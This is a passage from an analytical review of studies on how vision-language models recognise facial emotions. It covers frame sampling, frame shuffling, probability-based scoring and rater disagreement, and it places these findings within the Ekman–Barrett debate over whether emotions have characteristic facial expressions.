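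Slow sampling is much less of a problem for longer expressions. A smile that lasts four seconds appears in about four frames even at one frame per second. To capture a brief expression, a developer can have Gemini process only part of a video at a higher frame rate. Two seconds at ten frames per second uses 1,400 tokens, but the developer has to know which two seconds to select.

### Shuffling the frames

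Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models use the order of the frames. They gave each model video clips in their original order and again with the frames shuffled, so the pictures were the same but the movement made no sense. They used the 495 MAFW clips described earlier and 700 clips from DFEW, another in-the-wild dataset, with 100 for each of seven emotions. The table gives macro-F1 scores. The first two systems are conventional video classifiers trained on these datasets, and the rest are VLMs.

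| System | MAFW, in order | MAFW, shuffled | DFEW, in order | DFEW, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-DFER | 0.360 | 0.304 | 0.565 | 0.480 |
| HiCMAE | 0.399 | 0.335 | 0.573 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.376 | 0.363 | 0.601 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.274 | 0.262 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| EmotionQwen | 0.258 | 0.252 | 0.501 | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.245 | 0.251 | 0.455 | 0.453 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.297 | 0.271 |

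The classifiers lost 15 to 16 per cent of their F1. Most of the VLMs' scores changed by less than 5 per cent, and a few rose slightly. The largest loss among the VLMs was 9 per cent, for LLaVA-NeXT-Video on DFEW. Qwen2.5-VL labelled 135 of the 495 MAFW clips correctly in either order.

Shuffling the frames reduced recognition of surprise far more than recognition of most other emotions. On DFEW, it cut MAE-DFER's F1 for surprise from 0.63 to 0.36 and HiCMAE's from 0.57 to 0.25, while their scores for sadness hardly changed. This makes sense if surprise differs from other emotions in how suddenly the face changes. Gemini's score for surprise fell only from 0.63 to 0.59, so Gemini probably relied on how a surprised face looks in a still frame.

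Agarwal and colleagues conclude that VLMs treat a video as an unordered "bag of frames". That fits the results, but the comparison with the classifiers is uneven. The classifiers had trained on thousands of clips in natural order, so some of their drop in performance may have occurred because shuffled video was unfamiliar. The VLMs also seem to have received only about one frame per second, so shuffling a short clip would change little. With three frames, one in six random shuffles leaves the order unchanged. Repeating the test at five or ten frames per second would help show whether VLMs can't use order or had too few frames to use it.

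Georgiou and colleagues point out that the useful changes in a face can be short, weak, and hard to separate from irrelevant head movements. This is another reason order could matter less to a VLM, since a model that gets most of its correct answers from one clear frame has little to gain from such changes.

### VLMs compared with video classifiers

The same table contradicts the claim in the study's abstract that even the most sophisticated VLMs struggle to outperform specialised classifiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest F1 on DFEW and came between the two classifiers on MAFW, without any training on either dataset. On DFEW it labelled 63.3 per cent of the clips correctly, compared with 62.1 per cent for HiCMAE and 60.9 per cent for MAE-DFER. Its lead over HiCMAE is eight clips in 700, so it is safer to call the two models equal.

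The balanced test probably helped Gemini. Disgust and fear are rare in DFEW, so the classifiers had few examples to learn from, but in this test each counted as much as happiness. HiCMAE's F1 for disgust was 0.02, compared with 0.14 for Gemini, but it did better than Gemini on happy and neutral faces. Those common expressions would count for more in a test with the dataset's natural proportions.

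Other comparisons favour specialised training. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, reports that fine-tuned video models substantially outperform language-model systems without such training on DFEW. Agarwal and colleagues also cite FaVChat, a VLM built for facial video, which did much better on DFEW than a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters. Open VLMs often trail specialised systems, but a strong general-purpose model can match some of them.

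### Why more frames can lower the score

VLMs may miss expressions when frames are too far apart, but adding frames doesn't always help. Agarwal and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL and EmotionQwen on MAFW at 1, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 frames per second. Both models did best at five and worse at higher rates, and at high rates Qwen2.5-VL did worse than at one. Video-LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Video also peaked at five.

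The study's explanation is that many nearly identical frames draw the model's attention away from the few that matter. But the proportion of redundant frames alone can't explain the effect, because a 0.3-second expression takes up about 3 per cent of a ten-second clip whether the model gets five frames per second or 25.

The length of the input may be the problem. A model may handle sequences poorly when they are longer than those it trained on. If the software shrinks each frame to stay within a token limit, adding frames also reduces the detail in each face. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, which would need different fixes.

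Five frames per second may also not be the best rate for newer or larger models. Agarwal and colleagues left Gemini 2.5 Flash out of this experiment because they couldn't control the frames well enough through its interface. Google now documents a frame-rate setting, so someone could run the same test on current Gemini models.

### Describing the skipped frames in words

Agarwal and colleagues also tried to give the models information from the skipped frames without adding many visual tokens to the final prompt. Their method has two stages:

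1. The software takes sparse keyframes, for example one per second, and four more frames from each gap between them. The VLM examines the four frames from one gap at a time and writes a short description of how the face moves.
2. The VLM receives the keyframes with these descriptions between them, in chronological order, and chooses an emotion.

For the retirement video, the second stage might include a frame of the woman smiling, a sentence about her smile briefly fading, and another frame of her smiling. The model would then have some record of the worried look even though neither keyframe showed it.

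The method raised all the scores, but not by much.

| Model | MAFW, keyframes only | MAFW, with descriptions | DFEW, keyframes only | DFEW, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.245 | 0.273 | 0.455 | 0.482 |
| EmotionQwen | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.501 | 0.515 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 0.144 | 0.172 | 0.297 | 0.317 |

For Qwen2.5-VL on MAFW, this meant 18 more correct answers out of 495. Balanced fine-tuning had raised its F1 on the same clips to 0.315. Its bias toward certain labels therefore seems to have lowered its scores more than the missing frames did, or was at least easier to correct.

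Agarwal and colleagues overstate their case when they call the gains "diagnostically conclusive" evidence that important cues lie in the gaps, because the method also gives the model extra steps to examine the face and write about it. A control could have the model describe only the keyframes. Another comparison could give the model the same frames directly, since one keyframe and four frames from the gap make five per second, the rate at which the models already did best.

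Every change tested on the pictures lowered Qwen2.5-VL's F1, from 0.245 to between 0.240 and 0.179. The changes were circling the face in red, adding heatmaps or arrows to show movement, tracing the paths of the lips and eyebrows, and combining the frames into one large grid. The grid scored 0.201, so pasting a clip's frames into a single image is probably a poor way to show it to a model that accepts only still images. Grids leave fewer pixels for each face, and the markings make the pictures unlike those the encoder learned from.

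### Micro-expressions

A micro-expression is a brief, involuntary facial movement that can appear when someone tries to suppress an expression. It generally lasts no more than half a second, according to *MEGC2026* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competition on recognising micro-expressions. A VLM that samples one frame per second would miss a half-second movement half the time and a quarter-second one three-quarters of the time.

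Agarwal and colleagues blame missed micro-expressions for much of the VLMs' difficulty with video, but they don't report how many of their clips contain one. The gains from describing what happens between frames could have come from ordinary expressions, which also change between frames.

Fan and colleagues tested micro-expressions directly, using 24 short clips and two small VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B. One task was to classify the emotion as positive, negative or surprise. Without training, both models had a macro-F1 of 0.256 and an average recall of 0.333. A program that always gave the same answer would get these scores if that answer was right for 15 of the 24 clips. Its F1 would be 0.769 for that label and zero for the other two, which averages to 0.256. The models therefore probably gave one answer throughout, as GPT-4o seems to have done on FERBench, although Fan and colleagues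 interpret the scores as a sign of some basic ability.

Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on this question to 0.328 but left Qwen3-VL's at 0.256. When there were six emotions to choose from, neither model scored above 0.08 before or after training. Both models' written answers did become more like the reference answers. Qwen3-VL learned how descriptions of micro-expressions are worded without getting better at recognising them, and its score on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, rose from 0.066 to 0.204.

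In a second test, models counted the expressions in each of 30 longer videos. The untrained models were off by about 13 on average. They also classified individual expressions as micro-expressions or ordinary ones, with average recall of 0.50 and 0.54, where guessing would give 0.50. Larger models might do better, but these results give no reason to trust a small VLM's claim that someone's face briefly revealed a hidden feeling.

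### What sound and scene add

Faces in videos usually come with voices, words and surroundings. *MME-Emotion*, the benchmark by Zhang's team, tests models on this combination. Its 6,500 clips come from the test portions of public datasets and are divided among eight tasks. In some tasks, models identify an emotion, while in others they judge whether a speaker's attitude is positive or negative, or what the person intends. The researchers gave 20 models a list of possible labels for each question and told them to think step by step.

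The average recognition score was 29.4 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 39.3 per cent, although the researchers ran it without sound. Audio-Reasoner came second with 38.1 per cent, even though it accepts only sound and text and so had no access to the faces.

The difference between the two varied greatly by task. The table shows recognition scores in per cent and also includes HumanOmni, a specialised model that received both pictures and sound.

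| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures only | Audio-Reasoner, sound only | HumanOmni, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, laboratory recordings | 22.6 | 32.6 | 24.8 |
| Emotion, in-the-wild clips | 36.7 | 28.8 | 52.8 |
| Emotion, noisy clips | 57.6 | 47.6 | 68.4 |
| Several emotions at once | 50.6 | 41.1 | 34.3 |
| Positive, negative or neutral attitude | 48.2 | 62.2 | 32.1 |
| Finer degrees of attitude | 16.6 | 30.5 | 7.8 |
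| Intention | 28.1 | 23.4 | 15.8 |

(The eighth task, fine-grained emotion recognition, also favoured Gemini, by 38.6 to 9.1.)

Audio-Reasoner does better on attitude because it has access to the soundtrack. A reviewer may keep an almost neutral face while saying that a film was terrible, and a model without the soundtrack misses both the words and the tone. GPT-4o, also run without sound, scored 34.6 per cent on the three-way attitude question, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. In one clip that Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong, Zhang's team found that the person's fear was clear from the sound.

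Models that accept both pictures and sound didn't always do better. HumanOmni was the best of these three on in-the-wild and noisy clips, but Qwen2.5-Omni, which also accepts both, averaged 17.4 per cent over the whole benchmark. The researchers suggest that the two sources can conflict and that current models combine them poorly. For example, a person might laugh while describing something painful.

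The overall score of 39.3 per cent is a poor measure of how well Gemini reads faces because it averages tasks with different numbers of labels, and some of the source datasets focus on body movement or use footage from wearable cameras, which does not show the wearer's face. The study also reports no human scores on the same questions. A test limited to the visible expression, as in the short face videos of *Chehre* (2026), isolates the face better.

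### Newer models and live assistants

General video understanding has improved quickly since these tests. In *Perception Test 2026* (2026), the best accuracy on multiple-choice questions about videos was 91.4 per cent, up from 81.2 per cent a year earlier. Those questions don't measure performance on faces, though it is reasonable to expect some improvement there too. *TDMM-LM* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored well on natural images, still had trouble interpreting how facial movements develop.

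In *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (1 September 2026), Doshi and Lučić announced a mode in which the model chooses which parts of a video to load and can re-examine a short section at a higher frame rate. They say it can find split-second changes that are easy to miss at one frame per second. They report up to 88 per cent fewer tokens and up to 7 per cent higher accuracy, though PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* points out that the two figures come from different benchmarks.

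Google's announcement reports no test on facial expressions, and fleeting ones could be difficult. Something has to prompt the model to re-examine a particular second. A loud noise or a remark in the transcript could do so, but if a worried look falls between the frames the model sees first and nobody mentions it, the model may not go back. A request to check the woman's face just after the photographer lowers the camera would be much easier to follow than a request to find any hidden emotion.

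Live assistants have less opportunity to go back. Firebase's *Limits and specs*, Google's documentation for developers building live voice and video apps with Gemini, gives an input rate of one frame per second. It says this makes the service unsuitable for tasks that involve fast-changing video, such as commentary on high-speed sports. At that rate, an assistant on a video call may miss most of the caller's brief expressions, even if it hears every word.

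Pike's *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out* describes a model, previewed by the American AI company Thinking Machines, that processes a conversation in slices of 200 milliseconds. A 0.3-second expression would overlap two or three slices. On a test of counting repeated movements in live video, the model scored 35.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 scored 1.3 per cent, according to *Native Interaction Models* (jianyuh, 2026). Counting movements is easier to check than reading a face, but both require a model to follow changes as they happen. Pike noticed that the model was sometimes awkwardly slow to react to what it was shown, even in the company's own demonstrations.

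NVIDIA's *VideoFDB* is a more relevant test for conversation. It uses recordings of natural two-person video calls to check whether an assistant responds appropriately to gaze, facial expressions and body movements while the other person is still talking. An assistant could correctly label a puzzled face and still fail by carrying on with its explanation.

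## How scoring rules and human disagreement change the result

Most of the tests so far compared the answer a model typed with one correct label. Researchers can also obtain a model's answer in other ways, and the people who supply the labels often disagree with one another. Both the method and the disagreement can greatly affect the result. Two research teams tested VLMs using the same portraits and expert ratings, from a benchmark called EmoNet-Face-HQ. One found that VLMs did little better than guessing, while the other found that they agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did.

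### Forty emotions rated by four experts

In *EMONET-FACE*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) wanted a test that covered more than the usual six or seven emotions. They scanned a 946-page handbook on emotions, had GPT-4 extract the emotion nouns, and worked with psychologists to group the 170 resulting terms into 40 categories. The categories include social feelings such as embarrassment and gratitude, mental states such as doubt, and bodily states such as pain and intoxication.

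Image generators produced the benchmark's 2,500 portraits. A typical prompt described a close-up of a 70-year-old woman who seems to experience triumph. Age, gender and ethnicity varied across prompts. The correct answers are based on ratings by four annotators with psychology degrees, not on the emotion in the prompt. They scored each portrait on all 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7 (as intense as possible).

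Because the ratings have an order, the benchmark uses quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size:

κw = 1 − Σᵢⱼ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of portraits that the first rater rated i and the second rated j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if their ratings were unrelated.

Suppose one expert rates four portraits 0, 0, 4 and 6 for elation, and another rates them 0, 2, 4 and 4. The average squared difference between their ratings of the same portrait is 2. Pairing every rating from the first expert with every rating from the second gives an average squared difference of 9.5. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 2 / 9.5 = 0.79, while unweighted kappa is 0.33.

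The experts' average weighted kappa over all pairs and emotions was 0.20. Schuhmann and colleagues call this moderate, though it counts as slight under a common rule of thumb. They also report Krippendorff's alpha, which extends the same idea to any number of raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.58 for elation, 0.56 for amusement and 0.46 for anger, but −0.08 for interest, which means the experts agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

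Schuhmann and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous pictures rather than to annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, since interest may have no distinctive look in a still face. Having each expert rate some portraits twice would help confirm it, because experts who contradict their own earlier ratings also add to the disagreement.

Schuhmann and colleagues concluded that VLMs "on average do not offer a dependable improvement over random guessing" on this benchmark. They also trained a model, EmpathicInsight-Face, which consists of 40 small networks on top of a SigLIP 2 image encoder. Its agreement with the experts was statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with one another.

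EmpathicInsight-Face's training is hard to reconcile with the conclusion about VLMs. The model was trained first on 203,201 portraits labelled by Gemini 2.5 Flash, then on about 20,000 labelled by human experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the VLMs in the benchmark, and with one of the two prompts its answers were no better than random. The human labels may account for most of the model's performance, but it would be odd to pretrain a near-expert model on guesses. When labelling its portraits, Gemini was initially instructed to give the five most prominent emotions.

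### The prompt that demanded 25 emotions

*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) points out that the benchmark's zero-shot prompt required the model to list exactly 25 emotions for each face and leave out any it would rate 0. A model that detected three emotions therefore had to list 22 it had not detected. The software discarded any reply with the wrong number and tried again, up to 20 times. The experts themselves marked an average of 8.1 emotions per portrait.

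Hallmen and colleagues rescored the answers Schuhmann's team had published. They used only the five emotions with an alpha of at least 0.30 (elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude), because the experts agree too little on the others to provide a useful standard. The table shows some of the results. The second prompt included worked examples and did not require a fixed number of emotions.

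| Source of the ratings | Prompt | Emotions per portrait | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Zero-shot | 19.5 | 0.527 |
| A second expert | None | 8.1 | 0.468 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | With examples | 4.9 | 0.432 |
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 25.0 | 0.008 |
| Random ratings | None | 40.0 | 0.008 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | With examples | 4.7 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Zero-shot | 25.0 | −0.001 |

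Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from chance to nearly the experts' level on the same pictures when the prompt changed, so the low scores don't measure what the model can recognise.

It is less clear that the demand for 25 emotions caused the low scores. A model that adds 22 invented ratings should still rate elation higher for a laughing face than for a furious one, so its score should fall but stay above zero. Gemini 2.0 Flash named almost 20 emotions per portrait under the same prompt and did better than any other VLM. Hume Face, a commercial system that scores every portrait on 31 emotions, did about as well as a second expert. Claude scored zero with the prompt that had worked for Gemini. Matching some models' answers to the wrong portraits would produce scores much like these, but there is no direct evidence that the software did this.

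### Reading the probability of "yes"

Rescoring old answers can't show what a model left out of them. Hallmen and colleagues therefore tested 11 open VLMs, with between 1.3 and 14 billion parameters, in two ways. First, each model typed a list of emotions with ratings. Then it answered a separate question for each of the 40 emotions, in the form "Does this face express X?" For these questions the researchers ignored the printed answer and used the probabilities behind it:

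P(yes) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Here p(yes) is the total probability of tokens such as "Yes" and "yes" at the start of the answer, and p(no) is the same for "no". If p(yes) is 0.32 and p(no) is 0.63, then P(yes) is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.63) = 0.34. The model would print "No", but it gives "yes" a much higher probability for this face than for one where P(yes) is 0.01.

Small differences in P(yes) can be informative too. For one portrait, Gemma 4 12B typed ten emotions but left out elation, which three of the four experts had seen. The model's P(yes) for elation was only 0.011, but that was higher than for 84 per cent of the portraits.

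To compare such probabilities with ratings from 0 to 7, Hallmen and colleagues used quantile mapping, which keeps a model's ranking of the portraits and replaces its numbers with the experts':

rating = Q(F(p))

F(p) is the share of portraits on which the model's value is p or lower, and Q gives the expert rating at the same position when the expert ratings are sorted from lowest to highest.

Suppose the experts' elation ratings for ten portraits, from lowest to highest, are seven 0s, a 2, a 4 and a 6. The model's three highest probabilities are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02. The mapping turns 0.30 into a 6, 0.05 into a 4 and 0.02 into a 2, and the other seven portraits get 0. The model would have printed "No" for all ten. The researchers fitted the mapping on half the portraits and applied it to the other half, so that it couldn't use the ratings it would be scored against. They also applied the mapping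 to the typed ratings.

The table shows weighted kappa on the five emotions for some of the 11 models.

| Model | Parameters, billions | Typed ratings | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 10.3 | 0.482 | 0.592 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.5 | 0.423 | 0.580 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12.0 | 0.503 | 0.565 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.288 | 0.542 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.8 | 0.296 | 0.513 |
| Average of all 11 | | 0.425 | 0.553 |

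With typed ratings, the models' average score was below 0.468, the level of agreement between two experts, but with P(yes), all 11 models scored above it. They were about level with the smaller version of EmpathicInsight-Face, which scored 0.555, and three significantly exceeded it without any training on the task. MiniCPM-V, the smallest model, typed some of the worst ratings but came close to the average with P(yes), so much of its apparent weakness was in writing the list of ratings.

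The wording of the question had little effect in Hallmen and colleagues' tests. They tried three versions on each model, and all 33 results were above 0.468. Wording mattered far more in the robustness study, which scored typed answers.

### Where the gain comes from and where it stops

The new method both asked about one emotion at a time and read probabilities instead of text. Hallmen and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes on 500 portraits by asking for a rating from 0 to 7 for one emotion at a time. Using the digit the model printed raised the average kappa by 0.059 compared with the typed list. Averaging the eight digits, weighted by their probabilities, added another 0.048. Switching from digits to P(yes) then made no significant difference.

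Chatbot users usually can't see token probabilities, but these results suggest that they could get about half of the improvement by asking for a 0 to 7 rating of one emotion at a time. Asking for a plain yes or no is worse. When the researchers converted P(yes) to a yes or no with a cutoff of 0.5, the average kappa was 0.362, lower than for the typed list, because two answers can't express intensity.

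Most of the gain also depends on the mapping. Without it, the average rose only from 0.394 to 0.415, and just two models were significantly above the experts' agreement. The mapping corrects for a model that answers "yes" too rarely or too often, but it requires expert ratings of similar pictures, which a person uploading one photograph doesn't have. The models are therefore better at ranking the faces than at answering questions about any single face.

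The researchers also began each model's answer with "Answer:", because three of the models otherwise gave almost no probability to either "yes" or "no" as the first token. One of these was GLM-4.6V-Flash, the best model in the study. A fourth, Gemma 3 4B, still answered without the prefix, but its kappa fell by 0.139, to below the experts' level.

It is also fairly easy for a model to agree with one expert better than a second expert does, because each expert has personal habits, such as rating gratitude generously. Averaging several experts cancels some of these out. The average of three experts agreed with the fourth at 0.563, while the models averaged 0.543 on the same terms. Only GLM-4.6V-Flash was significantly above the three experts, and six models were significantly below them. On anger, the models' average of 0.458 was lower than even the 0.468 agreement between two individual experts.

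The result is not limited to the five chosen emotions. When scored with P(yes) over all 40, every model was still significantly above the experts' agreement. That agreement was only 0.202, so a model can exceed it and still be a poor guide to whether a face shows doubt.

Fine-tuning made little difference when Hallmen and colleagues trained eight of the models on 19,451 yes-or-no questions about other EmoNet portraits. The P(yes) scores of six didn't change significantly. UniFER-7B, by contrast, improved by 15 percentage points after training on labelled faces. The two studies used different pictures and very different amounts of data, but part of UniFER-7B's improvement may have come from learning which label to type, which matters less when scores are read from probabilities.

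The largest uncertainty is whether any of this applies to real faces. The portraits are synthetic, and an image generator may draw elation the way captions usually describe it, which could make the portraits easier for a VLM. Hallmen and colleagues also tested the models on the 2,052 posed FACES photographs that Wang had used to compare age groups. On these photographs, P(yes) raised accuracy by an average of only 3.0 percentage points, and two models got worse. After the researchers removed the neutral faces, P(yes) lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points across the ten models with usable typed answers.

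Each FACES photograph has a single correct expression, so the test gave no credit for judging intensity, the source of much of the gain on the portraits. A better test would use photographs from daily life, each rated by several experts, and include the large commercial models, which Hallmen and colleagues left out. For now, the study is strong evidence that the original benchmark underestimated VLMs, but much weaker evidence that they can match experts on ordinary photographs.

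### Thirty opinions on one video

Four raters are too few to show how opinion divides on a particular face. *Chehre*, the set of short face videos mentioned earlier, has about 30 raters for each of its 2,111 videos. In it, 203 people at a North American university recorded themselves acting out 40 common emojis and wrote down what each emoji meant to them. Software then transferred their movements to 42 synthetic faces to hide their identities. The transfer may have lost some fine movements, but the raters and the models both judged the synthetic versions.

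For each emoji, the researchers chose up to six labels from the performers' descriptions. A separate group of 1,242 people scored how well each label fitted a video, from 0 to 3, and picked the best and second-best label or "None". Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.305 for the best label and 0.235 for the second-best. The raters were mostly women of about 20 from one university, so a more varied group might have agreed even less.

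The researchers then gave six VLMs the videos and the same lists of labels. Most models received 32 frames from each video. A model's first choice counted as correct if it was the label that raters scored highest on average. The last column shows how often a model gave "None" as one of its two choices although people saw a clear expression.

| Model | First choice correct, % | Wrongly chose "None", % |
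|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 42.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 33.2 | 29.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 31.4 | 60.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 20.9 | 59.6 |

The open models often failed to report an expression that people saw, much as Qwen2.5-VL had overused "neutral" on the MAFW clips. GPT-5.6-Terra ran without reasoning and might have done better with it.

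People wouldn't get 100 per cent on this test, so an accuracy of 43.5 per cent may not be as poor as it sounds. Suppose 12 of 30 raters call a face amazed, 10 excited and 8 surprised. If "amazed" is the correct answer, a randomly chosen rater has a 40 per cent chance of being right. The fairest comparison for the models would be how often individual raters match the group, but the study doesn't report this.

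The models did much better on videos where the raters agreed more. In a second test, they scored every label from 0 to 3, as the raters had. Gemini's top label matched the raters' on 60 per cent of the 300 videos with the least disagreement, but on only 27 per cent of the 300 with the most. GPT-5.6-Terra's figures were 59 and 33 per cent.

### Reproducing the disagreement

*Chehre* also tested whether a model could reproduce the range of human answers. Each model scored the labels 25 times per video, using one of two methods. Random sampling repeats the same prompt and lets chance affect which tokens the model picks. Persona prompting tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone very friendly and submissive. Combining five levels of friendliness with five of dominance gave 25 personas.

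The personas did change the answers. For one video, Qwen2.5-Omni dropped "amazed" and "excited" and kept only "surprised" when it had an unfriendly, dominant persona.

The researchers measured coverage, the percentage of human raters whose scores were close to at least one of the model's sets of scores. The table gives coverage for the 300 videos with the most disagreement.

| Model | One answer | 25 random samples | 25 personas |
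|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 | 76 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 56 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 28 | 40 | 56 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23 | 27 | 36 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 25 | 29 | 26 |

Coverage never falls as a model adds answers, so the first column can't be fairly compared with the other two. A model could also get high coverage by answering erratically. Qwen2.5-Omni had the highest coverage but picked the raters' top label less often than Gemini or GPT-5.6-Terra. It also came closest to the raters on other measures, including the average score for each label, so its answers may not have been merely erratic. A program that gave random scores would be a useful comparison, because the human scores on the most disputed videos are also widely spread.

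The personas vary in friendliness and dominance, but the researchers didn't compare them with raters who had those traits. A model could therefore produce the right mix of answers without being able to predict which raters would disagree.

On the disputed videos, averaging 25 answers from different personas raised GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy on the top label from 33 to 44 per cent, and averaging random samples raised Gemini's from 27 to 39 per cent. On the videos where people agreed, averaging lowered Gemini's accuracy from 60 to about 55 per cent, so averaging seems to help mainly when a face is ambiguous.

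### Do emotions have characteristic expressions?

Raters might disagree because they make mistakes, or because a face alone doesn't contain the answer. Which explanation is right depends partly on a dispute in psychology that long predates VLMs.

According to Ekman's basic emotion theory, people in all cultures share a small set of evolved emotions, each with a characteristic expression. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, is the best-known critic of this view. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain creates each instance of an emotion from learned concepts, past experience and the current situation. An angry person may scowl, but may also laugh, cry or sit very still, depending on the situation.

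*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for the common assumption that people can readily infer someone's emotion from facial movements. It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But it identified three problems: people express the same emotion with different movements, the same movement can accompany different emotions, and researchers haven't done enough to account for context and culture.

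In Western studies, people scowl in only 35 per cent of cases when they are angry, according to a later paper by Barrett and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* (2026), as reported in InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026).

The second problem matters just as much for anyone trying to read a face. Suppose a man is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 35 of those 100. He also scowls in 5 per cent of the other 900 moments, or 45 times, because he is concentrating or the sun is in his eyes. Anger accounts for 35 of his 80 scowls, so seeing a scowl raises the probability that he is angry from 10 to 44 per cent. But an observer who always took a scowl for anger would be wrong more often than right, and one who relied on scowls to detect anger would miss the 65 angry moments when he didn't scowl.

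Context can reverse the meaning of a face. The Association for Psychological Science's *In Reading Facial Emotion, Context Is Everything* describes a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams in which she looks enraged, with her eyes tightly closed and her teeth bared. The full photograph shows her on court with a clenched fist, celebrating a win over her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A benchmark of cropped faces removes this context. Including it has a drawback, though, because a model could then label the victory without using the face.

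Barrett and colleagues also criticise how researchers have collected expressions. Earlier studies often gave people a short cue, such as the death of a cousin, and asked what face they would make. Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* reports Barrett's view that such cues produce stereotypes, such as a frown for sadness. In a 2021 study, she and her co-authors instead used photographs of professional actors, and found that their expressions of the same emotion varied considerably. Because the actors were performing, the study shows that skilled performers don't rely on one face per emotion, but it doesn't show how people look when they really feel the emotion.

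### Replies and attempts at a compromise

Defenders of characteristic expressions have explanations for the 35 per cent figure. Ekman has long argued that people learn "display rules" about when to hide or exaggerate a feeling, so an angry employee may not scowl at a manager. Mild anger may also produce no visible movement. Both points are reasonable, but they can make the theory hard to test. If a missing scowl can always be explained in one of these ways, it can never count as evidence against the theory. To test it, a researcher would have to predict when people will suppress an expression.

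Other researchers agree that six emotions are too few but still think faces carry detailed information. Cowen and Keltner, whose work *Chehre* builds on, found in 2020 that naturalistic expressions can convey 28 kinds of feeling, with gradual transitions between them. That range would explain why a test with six labels produces many apparent errors. But their finding is about the emotions observers perceive, not what the person felt.

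van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, tried to reconcile the two theories from an evolutionary perspective. They suggested that basic emotion theory explains emotions as states that regulate the body, while the theory of constructed emotion explains feelings. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, responded with an article subtitled *More Than a Feeling*. Their theory covers the regulation of the body as well as conscious experience, so they can't accept a division that leaves them only the second half.

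The forum post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* argues that older parts of the brain, such as the brainstem, produce some innate behaviours, while the cortex learns emotion concepts. On this view, some smiles could be innate even though people learn the category "happiness". This is compatible with much of the evidence on both sides, but it gives little help in interpreting a photograph, because an innate smile and a polite one can look very similar.

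The rater studies don't settle the dispute either. Schuhmann and colleagues see the disagreement among their experts as support for the constructed view, but believers in basic emotions would also expect people to disagree about contemplation or the meaning of an emoji. They could point out that the experts agreed fairly well on anger and surprise, which are on Ekman's list, but the experts could have learned to read those expressions from the same films.

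### What machine learning adds to the dispute

Some scientists hoped that AI would settle the matter, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). The article says that in 2005 emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83 per cent happy, 9 per cent disgusted, 6 per cent fearful and 2 per cent angry. The program had to divide every face among a fixed set of emotions, so these percentages are less precise than they look.

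In a 2026 paper, Barrett and colleagues examined machine-learning studies from both camps. According to InternetUA's summary, the models couldn't settle the dispute because they reproduced the assumptions and examples that the researchers had built into them. If a researcher asks actors to show anger, keeps only the photographs with clear scowls, and trains a classifier on them, the classifier will label new scowls "angry" with high accuracy. That accuracy doesn't measure how often angry people scowl, because the researcher removed the other angry faces before training.

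*Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (Westlin, Singh and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this problem directly in brain research. It reanalysed data from a study that had linked brain patterns to 34 emotion categories. The reanalysis allowed for the same emotion varying from one instance to the next, and it no longer found the original links. Barrett is a co-author, and the new method has assumptions too, so the result doesn't prove the original study wrong, but it does show that the choice of analysis can determine the finding.

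*Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts* examined the same risk with 12 research groups. They all used the same recordings of 30 volunteers' bodily responses and reported feelings as they watched videos meant to cause fear, boredom, relaxation or amusement. Sharing the data makes it easier to tell whether groups disagree about emotion or have used different methods.

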